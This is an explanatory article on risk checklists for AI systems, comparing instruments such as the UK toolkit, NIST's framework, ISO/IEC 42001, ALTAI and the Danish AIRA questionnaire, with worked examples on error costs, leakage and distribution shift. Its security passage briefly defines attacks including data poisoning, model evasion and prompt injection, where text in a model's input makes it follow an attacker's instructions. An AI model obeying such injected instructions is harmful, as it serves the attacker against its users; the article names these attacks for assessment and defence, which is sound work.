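# Risk checklists for AI systems: assessing generalisation, opacity, security and legal exposure

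## What an AI risk checklist is and what it covers

A risk checklist for an AI system is a fixed list of questions or conditions that assessors work through to find and record what could go wrong. Companies use these checklists before releasing a product, and government departments use them before buying one. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, is a recent example. Some questions are technical (did anyone test the system on data from the place where it will run?) and some are legal or organisational (which laws apply, and who answers for a mistake?). Checklists commonly cover four kinds of failure: the system performs badly on new data, nobody can explain its decisions, somebody attacks it, or its use breaks the law.

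AI needs its own risk checklists because most current systems are built with machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. In machine learning, developers choose a type of model and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* that the examples give the right output for only some possible inputs, so the model's behaviour on the rest is uncertain. Developers also tend to use machine learning for tasks where the correct answer is hard to define formally, so testers have no full specification to test against.

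Siebert and colleagues worked on a case from Fujitsu's accounting centre, where a model sorts purchase requests into categories. Staff used to do the sorting, and the model learned from their past decisions. When it puts a request in the wrong category, the cause is hard to find because no programmer wrote a faulty rule. Fujitsu therefore added a monitoring system with expert correction rules, and retrained the model whenever too many errors accumulated. Code review is still useful for the training procedure and the program that runs the finished model, which are ordinary software covered by existing standards. For everything else, an assessor has to ask about data, tests, use and law.

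### Checklist, risk assessment, audit, conformity assessment

An AI risk checklist is a fixed set of questions that a project team answers about a model. For example, a team building a model to predict which of a bank's loan applicants will fail to repay might answer forty questions, including whether the loan records cover recent years.

A risk assessment is the whole process of identifying, analysing and ranking risks, and a checklist may be part of it. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) follow ISO, the international standards body, in defining risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. So the bank's assessors also have to estimate how often the model will turn away people who would have repaid, and how much harm that does compared with, say, a theft of customer data.

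An audit is a check by people who did not build the system. The bank might hire a firm to rerun the model on a sample of old loans. Auditors sometimes act without being asked. In Gender Shades, a study that Tan and colleagues mention, outside researchers tested face-analysis products already on the market.

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A company that sells a credit-scoring model in the EU will need one under the EU AI Act, which classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) stresses that a voluntary certificate cannot replace this assessment, although tables that match one framework's clauses to another's can give the impression that it can.

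### Counting errors

Many checklist questions concern how often a system is wrong, and a single error rate is a poor answer to them. A confusion matrix is a table that separates the kinds of right and wrong answers a classifier gives. Suppose that the bank runs its model on 1,000 old loans, of which 50 ended in default:

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted default | 40 true positives | 50 false positives |
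| Model predicted repayment | 10 false negatives | 900 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (40 + 900) / 1,000, or 94%. Always predicting repayment would score 95% but catch no defaulters, so recall and precision are more useful here. Recall is the share of real defaulters that the model caught, 40 / 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its warnings that were right, 40 / 90, or about 44%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.57.

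Now suppose that a second model catches 20 defaulters and wrongly flags 30 good borrowers. Its accuracy is also 94%. The bank would lose more money with this second model, and fewer reliable applicants would lose a loan. Which of the two is better depends on what each kind of error costs and who pays for it, and nothing in the table settles that. Siebert and colleagues make the general point that a false positive and a false negative may have different costs. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), has a footnote to the same effect: accuracy may be the wrong measure for an application, and false positives, false negatives and the F1 score help to show whether it is. (The European Commission set up this independent group in 2018.)

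### The four areas

**New data.** A model generalises when it does about as well on new cases as on the cases used to build it. The difference between the two results is the generalisation gap. This gap tends to widen under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data used to build the model. Shift that develops over time after release is called drift. Tan and colleagues note that researchers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from their own data, which assumes that data in the outside world are similar. A chatbot can pass such a test and then fail on misspellings or an unfamiliar dialect. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore recommends pairing accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. One ALTAI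 question is whether the developers made sure that their data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment where the system will work. At the bank, that question might reveal that every loan record dates from years of low unemployment.

**Opacity.** A model is opaque when people cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. NIST distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user). The High-Level Expert Group on AI concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model gave a particular output. For such cases it suggests other measures, including traceable records and plain statements of what the system can and cannot do. Its central question is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" A team can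 truthfully answer yes even if the explanation was easy to follow but wrong about the model. The UK government asks a more searching question, which is who needs to be able to explain the outputs and whether those people can do it.

**Security.** An AI system has the weaknesses of any software and some of its own. ALTAI lists three kinds of attack, which are data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model evasion (getting the model to classify an input as the attacker wishes) and model inversion (inferring the model's parameters). It includes the question "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", which means deliberately attacking the system to find its weak points. Fixed lists probably go out of date fastest in security. The three attacks in the 2020 list do not include prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker's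 instructions. The UK government's 2026 toolkit names it. The draft catalogue of attacks in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment since 9 November, concentrates on agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own.

Whether a use of an AI system is lawful depends on what people do with the system and where, so testing the model alone can't show that it is. The EU AI Act, for instance, ties its duties to a system's intended purpose. The UK government asks teams which laws and regulators matter in their context, and gives a minimum list that includes human rights, equality, data protection and intellectual property law. NIST makes one general recommendation, that organisations should understand, manage and document the legal requirements that involve AI. A team of engineers will usually need a lawyer to answer legal questions, though it can answer most questions about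 drift from its own records.

### Two lines of descent

Today's checklists draw on two sets of earlier work. The first comes from engineering and management. Software engineers have long used quality models, which break "quality" into attributes that can be specified and measured. Siebert and colleagues started from the usual reference, the ISO/IEC 25010 standard, when they drew up their model for Fujitsu. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how machine learning prototypes become working products, places their model beside the "ML test score" of Breck and colleagues, a scoring sheet with requirements for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. Both describe what a good system should have, while the study's aim was to observe what practitioners do under pressure.

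Dhiman traces risk management standards from ISO 31000, a general vocabulary for risk in organisations, through its adaptation to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, to the NIST framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Risk assessment is older than these standards, and engineers relied on it for nuclear power plants and civil aviation. When software developers adopted it, they mostly looked for risks to the developer. Tan and colleagues reviewed two older classifications of software risk and found that only one of twelve risks in the first and two of sixty-four in the second concerned users, society or the environment.

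The other ancestor is the impact assessment, which grew out of studies of how planned projects would affect the environment and people nearby. One example is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for government bodies about automated decision systems. Its questions cover social, economic and environmental impact, system complexity, data management and procedural fairness. Tan and colleagues called it comprehensive in 2022, but also reported criticisms that it has no well-defined classification of impacts to guide the person filling it in and that it does not cover the system in detail.

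A software quality model can be precise about response times but have little on the applicant who was denied a loan. An impact questionnaire can describe that applicant's situation well without ever establishing how often the AI model makes mistakes. Most newer lists draw on both traditions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, for example, calls for a fundamental rights assessment before anyone starts on its technical questions.

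### Five instruments compared

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has nine risk categories: financial; legal and regulatory compliance; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress; technical robustness; security; and people and the environment. A team of engineers, lawyers, security staff and users works through the toolkit's questions, enters the risks in a workbook and rates the likelihood and impact of each on a five-point scale. The guidance describes the questions as an incomplete starting point.

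NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST is now revising it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation runs its AI work. By Dhiman's count, it has 38 controls under nine objectives. ALTAI groups its questions under seven requirements from the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. The group revised an earlier version of the list after a 2019 trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies.

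The fifth list is for software architects, the people who decide how the parts of a system fit together. Bucaioni, Kazman and Pelliccione set out its 40 checks in *A Checklist of Quality Concerns for Architecting ML-Intensive Systems* (October 2025). They refined the list by interviewing experts, then asked 25 practising architects in a workshop how important each check was and how far their own systems met it.

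| Instrument | New data | Explanation | Security | Law | What serves as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Questions on drift and on unexpected situations and data | A category of its own | A category of its own, with links to the government's general cyber assessment | A category of its own, with a minimum list of laws | Written entries in a workbook; tests and metrics as suggestions |
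| NIST framework | "Valid and reliable", with realistic test sets | "Explainable and interpretable" | "Secure and resilient" | One general requirement | Measurements, with a record of what nobody measured |
| ISO/IEC 42001, after Dhiman | Model drift as a listed source of risk | Lack of explainability as a listed source of risk | Same structure as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 | Left to context, contract or legislation | Evidence about the organisation's processes, for an outside auditor |
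| ALTAI, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI | Questions on representative data and on monitoring accuracy | Questions on whether users received and understood explanations | Three named attacks, certification, red-teaming | Mainly data protection and fundamental rights | The team's own answers |
| Bucaioni and colleagues | Checks on validation with new data and on changing inputs | No check on explaining decisions | A check on defence against cyber-attacks | No general check; one on outside safety certification | Yes or no |

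NIST comes closest to demanding test results. Under NIST's *Measure*, a companion guide to the function of the same name, organisations should start by measuring the most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure, so that gaps in measurement are visible. However, organisations can skip the measurements without losing any certification, because the framework is voluntary and offers none.

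Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, typically for three years, and auditors return every year. They assess how the organisation works, so a company could keep excellent records, hold the certificate and still release a weak model. The standard does not set conditions that a particular system must meet before it goes on the market.

The UK toolkit falls somewhere in between. Several of its questions ask how the team measures or tests something, and the guidance suggests accuracy, precision, recall and expert judgement as ways to assess how likely a risk is. Metrics with defined acceptable limits appear in an illustrative list of treatments for poor accuracy, so a team may see them only after deciding that accuracy is a problem. The guidance does not make any test result a condition for moving on.

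The last two lists can be completed with bare answers. Bucaioni and colleagues include the question "Do you have tests that monitor changes in input distributions?", and an architect can answer yes without reporting what the tests found. They wrote the list to help with design, and a yes or no may be enough to remind a designer that something is missing, but such an answer is much weaker grounds for approving a release. ALTAI has the same limit, and in its disclaimer the experts give no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

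The UK toolkit, ALTAI and the architects' list set no minimum performance for a system, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. This is defensible, because a loan model and a tumour detector can fail in very different ways, but it means that two organisations can complete the same list honestly and approve very different systems.

### Which qualities are hard to test

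A checklist question is of little use if the person who receives it cannot answer it. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (February 2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues criticise ISO/IEC 25059, the existing quality standard for AI systems, for mixing qualities of the whole system with qualities of the machine learning component inside it. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. For example, the standard includes "co-existence", a product's ability to share an environment with other products without harming them, which a data scientist who has only the model cannot test. This matters most when one firm builds the model and another builds the product around it.

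The team copied 163 quality attributes word for word from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, one of them from Booking.com, and put each on a card. Two people with a background in software engineering and two with a background in data science sorted the cards and merged duplicates, which left 80 groups. They then marked whether each group could be tested on the component, only on the whole system, or on the system but with consequences for what the component has to do. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion they settled on 44 groups that a developer can test on the component, and further rounds of defining and merging reduced these to 30 attributes in seven categories. Since four specialists differed this much over where a quality belongs, people with less training may also disagree when they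 are given such a list.

They then surveyed 22 invited practitioners in August and September 2025. The respondents described in their own words what they test or ought to test, giving 128 answers. About 19% of the answers concerned accuracy and similar measures. Inference quality, latency (how long the system takes to respond) and bias were the next most common, at around 6% each. Most other properties, including drift and privacy, came up only once or twice.

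The respondents also rated the 30 attributes for importance and for difficulty of testing. They found resistance (the ability to withstand malicious use) the hardest to test, followed by resilience (keeping up an acceptable service through technical trouble), societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. The easiest were use of computing resources, ease of retraining, ease of monitoring, reproducibility and speed, most of which a computer can log. Three of the five hardest attributes fall under security and opacity, two of the four areas.

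Respondents gave mixed ratings to attributes related to generalisation. They rated robustness among the five most important attributes, but domain adaptability, a component's capacity to work in a related field it was not trained for, among the five least important. Explainability was also in the bottom five. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because research has not yet produced effective ways to test explanations. Another possibility is that people play down what they do not know how to check, but the survey cannot show which is right.

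The survey had only 22 respondents, and it recorded their impressions of difficulty but did not measure how long a test took or how often it failed. More than half either did not know the concept of quality attributes or had only read about it. All 22 agreed that considering such attributes helps detect problems earlier that would otherwise appear only in production, but they were giving an opinion on a statement the researchers had written. The ranking is probably more trustworthy than this agreement, since the respondents had less reason to be polite about it.

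In the model, legal compliance falls under "responsible AI". Respondents were more divided on this category than on any other, and it had the most respondents rating it as not important to test. Lewis and colleagues guess that the tests may seem too much work for what they yield, or that developers may assume someone else deals with these matters earlier, while collecting and preparing the data.

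## Preparing the assessment: the system, the people and the consequences of error

Before starting a checklist, a team needs a written statement of what the system is for. "Detect fraud" is too vague to assess. Suppose a government agency wants a model to screen small firms' grant applications. If the model mistakenly flags an honest firm, the firm's payment is delayed when a caseworker checks flagged applications, but the firm loses its grant when the model rejects applications by itself. The error rate could be the same in both cases, so testing the model would not reveal this difference.

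### Where the system should work

The statement also has to cover the conditions of use, which engineers working on automated driving call the operational design domain. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so its makers specify the roads and weather they designed it for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes that developers and auditors do the same for AI systems in general.

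Khlaaf's version has five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise (such as sensors, training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors go through every heading, even where they expect no risk. For the grant model, the result might specify one grant scheme, the current online form, firms with fewer than fifty employees, and at most 500 applications a week, with a caseworker reading every flagged one. Assessors can then ask what would happen if each item changed, for example if the agency opened the scheme to charities, or if applications tripled and the caseworkers stopped reading closely.

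Khlaaf objects that most assessments of algorithms examine general properties without saying where the system will operate. The problem is worst for general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general.

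Describing an operational design domain works well for an agency that buys a chatbot for one task. It helps the chatbot's developer less, because the developer cannot foresee every task and a written boundary does not keep users within it. A careful team would also write down the most likely uses outside the boundary. Khlaaf proposed describing the domain but did not test whether teams that do so find more hazards than teams that don't.

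### Who is affected, and who answers

Khlaaf also distinguishes a system's requirements, which express what its owner wants, from its safety, which concerns harm to others. A system can do exactly what its owner wants and still cause harm. The grant model, for example, could meet every target the agency sets and still delay payments to hundreds of honest firms.

The list of affected people has to include more than the users. In the grant example, the users are caseworkers, but the model makes predictions about applicants and learned from the files of earlier applicants, who may not know their files were used. A delayed grant can also affect employees whose wages depend on it, even though they appear in no file. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes questions about who feels the effects of the system's output, whether those people need to know that AI was involved, and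 how the team will protect vulnerable users.

If a person is supposed to check the output, the team should write down what that person is expected to do. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting errors and being accountable, and warns that vagueness about the role hides risks. For example, a caseworker who has the authority to overrule the model but only two minutes per file can be blamed for errors they didn't have time to catch.

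The team then has to decide who answers which question. The UK toolkit's assessment team includes engineers, lawyers, security staff and users, as well as a governance officer to lead, senior leaders to set how much risk is acceptable, and experts in the field of use. The toolkit groups its questions by category of risk rather than by who can answer them. One question is what level of performance the system must maintain. An engineer can measure performance, but what level is good enough depends on the consequences of errors, which the engineer may not know.

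### How a Danish agency built its questionnaire

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 employees, runs Denmark's central business register and paid out Covid-19 compensation. It had put 22 AI systems into use. *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher, 2021) describes how the agency and the IT University of Copenhagen built a questionnaire called AIRA (Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment) between April 2019 and March 2021. They used action design research, in which researchers build a tool inside an organisation and revise it as people there try it out. Nagbøl spent roughly every other week at the agency. About 30 meetings shaped the design, including twelve one-to-one sessions with the leader of the agency's machine learning lab.

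The team modelled AIRA on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Key people at the agency thought that the Canadian questionnaire had too little on algorithms and data, lacked clear roles and followed Canadian law too closely. The first version of AIRA therefore had ten new questions, including ones on the learning algorithm, the sources of training data, the model's errors and whether a human took part in the decision. The researchers and the agency's data scientists applied it to three systems: a validator that checks business documents for compliance, a filter that preprocesses documents, and an identification check. The lab's leader thought the idea would probably work but wanted more on privacy and the business side's needs. Some of those involved also wanted an overall risk score like the Canadian one.

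In the second round, the team added much more detail to the questionnaire on training data and the purpose of each system. They tried it on two more systems, one for compensation and one for fraud, and found that a single questionnaire for everyone did not work. Data scientists struggled with questions about business objectives and how understandable the model needed to be. One of them said the business unit should define the need for transparency, and a data scientist could then build the best model within that limit. Answering all the questions in one meeting also took too long, especially since each person could answer only some of them. The team decided that people should fill in their parts beforehand and use the meeting for discussion. They also gave up on calculating a risk score.

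For the third round the researchers split the questionnaire into three modules:

- Staff from the unit that will use the system fill in the first. They describe what they need from it, what follows from each kind of right or wrong output, whether a human receives the output, and whether that person can instantly tell if it is true.
- The data scientist who built the model fills in the second. It covers predictive performance, training data, personal data, six types of bias, how far people can follow the model's reasoning, and which other systems would fail if this one did. It also has a question about situations in which nobody should use the model, which is close to asking for the limits of its operational design domain.
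- Both sides complete the third together, in a meeting with a facilitator. Its questions include "Does the model solve the business need?" and "Is the model interpretable enough?" The agency cannot put the system into production until every answer is yes.

The third module has no numerical thresholds, so the participants decide what counts as "enough". The researchers left thresholds out deliberately. They prescribed which aspects to assess but not which methods or metrics to use, because technology changes and because experts who see an assessment as a formality are hard to involve if it requires too much paperwork. As with the UK toolkit, the disadvantage is that two teams could in good faith settle for different standards.

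The team tried this version on six systems: a selector of industry codes, the identification check again, a system for bankruptcy reports, and three for compensation (fixed costs, salaries and the self-employed). The researchers concluded that some questions needed to be more readable and that preparation took participants too long. According to their list of trials, the joint module was used for only two of the six systems, fixed costs and salaries, so the part of AIRA used to decide whether a system goes live was tested the least.

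The evaluation of AIRA relied on feedback from its users. Nagbøl and colleagues state that they could not compare undesired outcomes with and without the tool, so they did not measure how many failures it prevented. They warn that an agency that fills in AIRA once and never returns to it may get a false sense of security.

The agency continued the work and, according to the IT University of Copenhagen, paid 956,657 kroner towards a project on managing risks after launch, which ran from 2022 to 2024. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl, Krancher and Müller, 2024) presents a wider framework for an AI system's whole life, and *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes how the agency checks for systems that have become less accurate or more biased since launch. The agency's continued investment is some evidence that its staff found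 AIRA useful, but they could have valued it for better records and conversations even if it prevented nothing.

### What each error costs

The most reusable part of AIRA is probably its consequence matrix. It has the same four cells as a confusion matrix, but the business staff fill each one with a description of what happens after that outcome. Combining the two matrices gives the expected consequences of using the system, good and bad. This requires both groups, because the data scientists know how often each outcome occurs and the business staff know what it leads to.

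In an invented example for the grant model, the agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent. In testing, the model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest applications.

| | Fraudulent application | Honest application |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 160 cases: the agency investigates and keeps its money | 490 cases: the agency investigates an honest firm, at 300 euros each |
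| Model passes it | 40 cases: the agency pays a fraudster, at 5,000 euros each | 9,310 cases: the firm receives its grant on time |

The missed frauds cost 40 × 5,000 = 200,000 euros and the wrongful investigations cost 490 × 300 = 147,000 euros, so errors cost 347,000 euros in total. With no screening, the agency would pay all 200 fraudsters and lose 1,000,000 euros. The model therefore saves 653,000 euros. As with the bank's loan model, the option that costs less is also less accurate (94.7% for the model, 98% for paying everyone).

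Now suppose that the model does worse in live use than in testing, catching 50% of the frauds and wrongly flagging 15% of the honest applications. It misses 100 frauds, which cost 500,000 euros, and triggers 1,470 wrongful investigations, which cost 441,000 euros. The total is 941,000 euros, so the saving shrinks to 59,000 euros. This figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the cost of running the model and of investigating the real frauds. If each of those investigations also costs 300 euros, the 100 frauds caught reduce the saving by another 30,000 euros.

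Whether screening saves money also depends on the assumed prices. With the test results, it saves money unless a wrongful investigation costs more than about 1,630 euros. With the live results, that limit falls to about 340 euros, barely above the assumed 300. A team that works this out before launch knows which estimates it needs to get right and how far performance can fall before the system is no longer worth using.

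In AIRA, business staff describe the consequences of error in words, and there are good reasons not to replace these descriptions with prices. The 300 euros might cover the caseworker's time, but not the harm to a small firm that misses payroll while it waits, or the distress of an honest owner under suspicion. A total also doesn't show who bears the errors. The cost would still be 147,000 euros if most of the 490 wrongly flagged firms belonged to owners from one ethnic minority. Some honest firms may also stop applying, and the matrix would not include them.

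The UK toolkit treats staff morale, public trust and strategic setbacks as impacts that cannot be quantified, and tells teams to agree on an impact score with experts and the people concerned. The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes such harms at five levels, from insignificant to severe. For access to public services, a brief inconvenience that shuts nobody out is insignificant, while a limited and reversible loss of access is minor. Such descriptions give people who disagree something specific to argue about, though the judgement remains subjective. It seems best to list these harms alongside the total in euros rather than convert them to money, because a made-up price is hard to recognise once someone has added it to the real ones.

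### What people overlook without a list

This preparation takes time, and a team might reasonably ask whether sensible people would think of the main risks anyway. Two studies are relevant, although neither compared people with and without a checklist.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, two for each of twelve kinds of failure, and drew many of them from reported incidents. In one, a cook asks for nut-free recipes for an allergic friend and gets a recipe that contains nuts. Each participant saw one scenario. Some read only how the chatbot was used and said what could go wrong, while others also read about the failure and rated how likely it was.

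Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named faults that a user can see in the output. About 28% of the responses mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% mentioned hallucination, where the output contains made-up information. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in reported incidents. Participants who instead read about a failure tended to rate those that come from how people use the system, such as students handing in generated essays, as more likely than other kinds. People may not think of a failure unprompted even if they find it believable once it is described.

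The harms participants named depended more on the situation than on the kind of failure. For a chatbot's failure of common sense, they named bodily injury in the nut-free dinner scenario, but wasted time and false beliefs in a trivia quiz. They tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure. A concrete setting seems to bring possible harms to mind, which is a reason to write down the conditions of use first.

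The participants were members of the public, not professional assessors. They were also unusually familiar with the technology, as 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Li and colleagues point out that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm. This could partly explain the lack of attention to malicious use.

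In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software around models trained by others. They interviewed 16 developers and surveyed another 86 practitioners about the concerns that came up. They then sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, under the same concerns, allowing an incident to count under more than one.

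| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (of 5) | Share of 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
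| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

(Pre-training data are what the original model learned from, and fine-tuning data are what a developer adds to adapt it.)

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on the output, had the lowest of eight importance ratings but figured in almost a third of incidents. In a typical case, a company let software dismiss employees with no human oversight. The ratings are weak support for this conclusion, because all eight lie between 4.21 and 4.56 and 81% of respondents still called this kind of use very or extremely important. The interviews support it better, because only six of the 16 developers brought up misuse, whereas 13 brought up harmful or biased output. The interviewees and the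 survey respondents were different people, but the pattern resembles the one in the chatbot survey: most people take misuse seriously when asked about it, and fewer think of it on their own. If that is right, a list of questions can help even a team that knows its subject well.

The incident database probably understates data problems, because people report what they can see, and a flaw in the training data usually shows up as an unreliable or biased output. The database also differs from the developers' work: 20% of incidents involved safety-critical systems, while only 12.5% of interviewees and 9.3% of survey respondents worked on such systems, and image-recognition software is far more common in the database. The low figures in the last four rows are therefore no reason to drop questions about data from a checklist.

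The interviews also show that developers seldom do the preparation this section describes. Fourteen of the 16 described testing their models for failures, but only three mentioned examining the datasets' contents, and only three mentioned working out who would use the software and what would be sensitive for them.

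## Checking whether the system will work on new data

Models often perform worse in live use than in testing, as in the grant example, and assessors can look for the likely causes before release. In 2018, for example, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on data from a place, time or population that its developers did not use.

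The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were right, according to a summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Its AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Earlier reports had been more favourable. In other outside tests, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

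### Why models do worse on new cases

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples as well as real ones. If all three people called Petersen in a bank's records defaulted on their loans, the model may learn to predict default from the name. To measure overfitting, developers hold back part of the data as a test set and check how much better the model does on the cases it learned from than on these unseen ones. When data are scarce, they can use cross-validation, in which they split the records into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. Simpler models and more data reduce overfitting, as does regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training.

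A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has partly fitted its choice to the test. One safeguard is to decide in advance what counts as a pass. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), requires this for more demanding applications. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends another safeguard, a separate testing team that collects its own data.

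Leakage is information in the training or test data that would not be available in real use. For example, hospital records may show which ward each patient ended up in. A model trained on these records will learn that patients in intensive care often had sepsis, but when a warning would help, the patient has not been moved yet. Testing on held-back records will not reveal the problem, because they contain the same field. Leakage also occurs when one patient's records appear in both the training and test data, because the model can then recognise the patient instead of the illness.

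A team can check whether each input would exist at the moment of prediction by writing down when it becomes available. They can then remove the inputs that come too late and test the system again. A surprisingly good result is a reason to do this check first. PROBAST, a checklist for judging studies of medical prediction models, includes a similar check.

Epic's model had a related fault. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the model's use of antibiotics as an input among the possible reasons for its poor results. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a warning based on that order gives them little new information. Evaluators can test for this by counting only the warnings that came before doctors acted. When Wong and colleagues did so for the second version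 of the model, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the hospital.

Professional researchers make the same mistake. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gathered published reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. This count does not show how common leakage is, because it covers only papers that somebody had checked. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. They proposed an information sheet on which researchers argue, point by point, that their results are free of leakage. In 2024, they and other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist for science that uses machine learning.

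A shortcut feature correlates with the right answer in the data but is otherwise unrelated to it. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system passes any test of similar photographs. An assessor should therefore ask what else differs between the positive and negative examples. Engineers can then change only the suspected feature, for instance by replacing the snow with grass, and see whether the answers change. They can also use explanation methods to see which parts of the image the model relied on. Changing features one at a time finds only the shortcuts somebody thought to look for.

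Distribution shift can arise when the training data leave out some conditions, such as stop signs in bad weather. It can also arise when the data come from a simulation, often because the dangerous situations are too rare to record, or when the mix of cases changes. Training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do badly at a hospital for military veterans, where different cases are common. The assessor should ask how the people, places and equipment in the data differ from those at the new site, and then have the team run the model on data from that site.

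Even if a model treats each kind of case exactly as before, its warnings become less reliable when positive cases become rarer. Take a model that catches 80% of positives and correctly clears 80% of negatives, and run it on 1,000 cases:

| | Half of cases positive | 7% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags (80% of positives) | 400 | 56 |
| Negative cases | 500 | 930 |
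| False alarms (20% of negatives) | 100 | 186 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 / 500 = 80% | 56 / 242 = 23% |

If *p* is the share of positives, *r* the share of positives that the model catches and *c* the share of negatives that it clears, the precision is *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). The AUC does not depend on *p*, so a team that reports only the AUC can miss a drop in precision when positives are rarer in use than in the test. Developers often build test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives because real positives are scarce, which makes precision look far too high. A team that knows the share of positives in the test and can estimate the share in use can check for this in a minute with the formula. To regain 80% precision with 7% positives, this model would have to clear about 98.5% of negatives instead of 80%.

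Drift can occur because new customers differ from old ones, or because people change their behaviour in response to the model, as fraudsters do when they learn what it flags. No test before release can rule out drift, so the checklist should cover how the team will notice it and who will act.

### Asking whether the data cover the conditions of use

Checklists commonly ask whether the data are representative, which is easy to answer with a vague yes. AIST offers a way to answer it with a count. Developers first list the attributes that distinguish one situation from another. For a system that reads traffic lights, these might be the colour of the light, the time of day and the weather. They then remove impossible combinations but keep rare ones that matter. In AIST's example, developers don't need data on summer snow in Tokyo, but they should include snow on the ground in winter, even though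 it is rare there.

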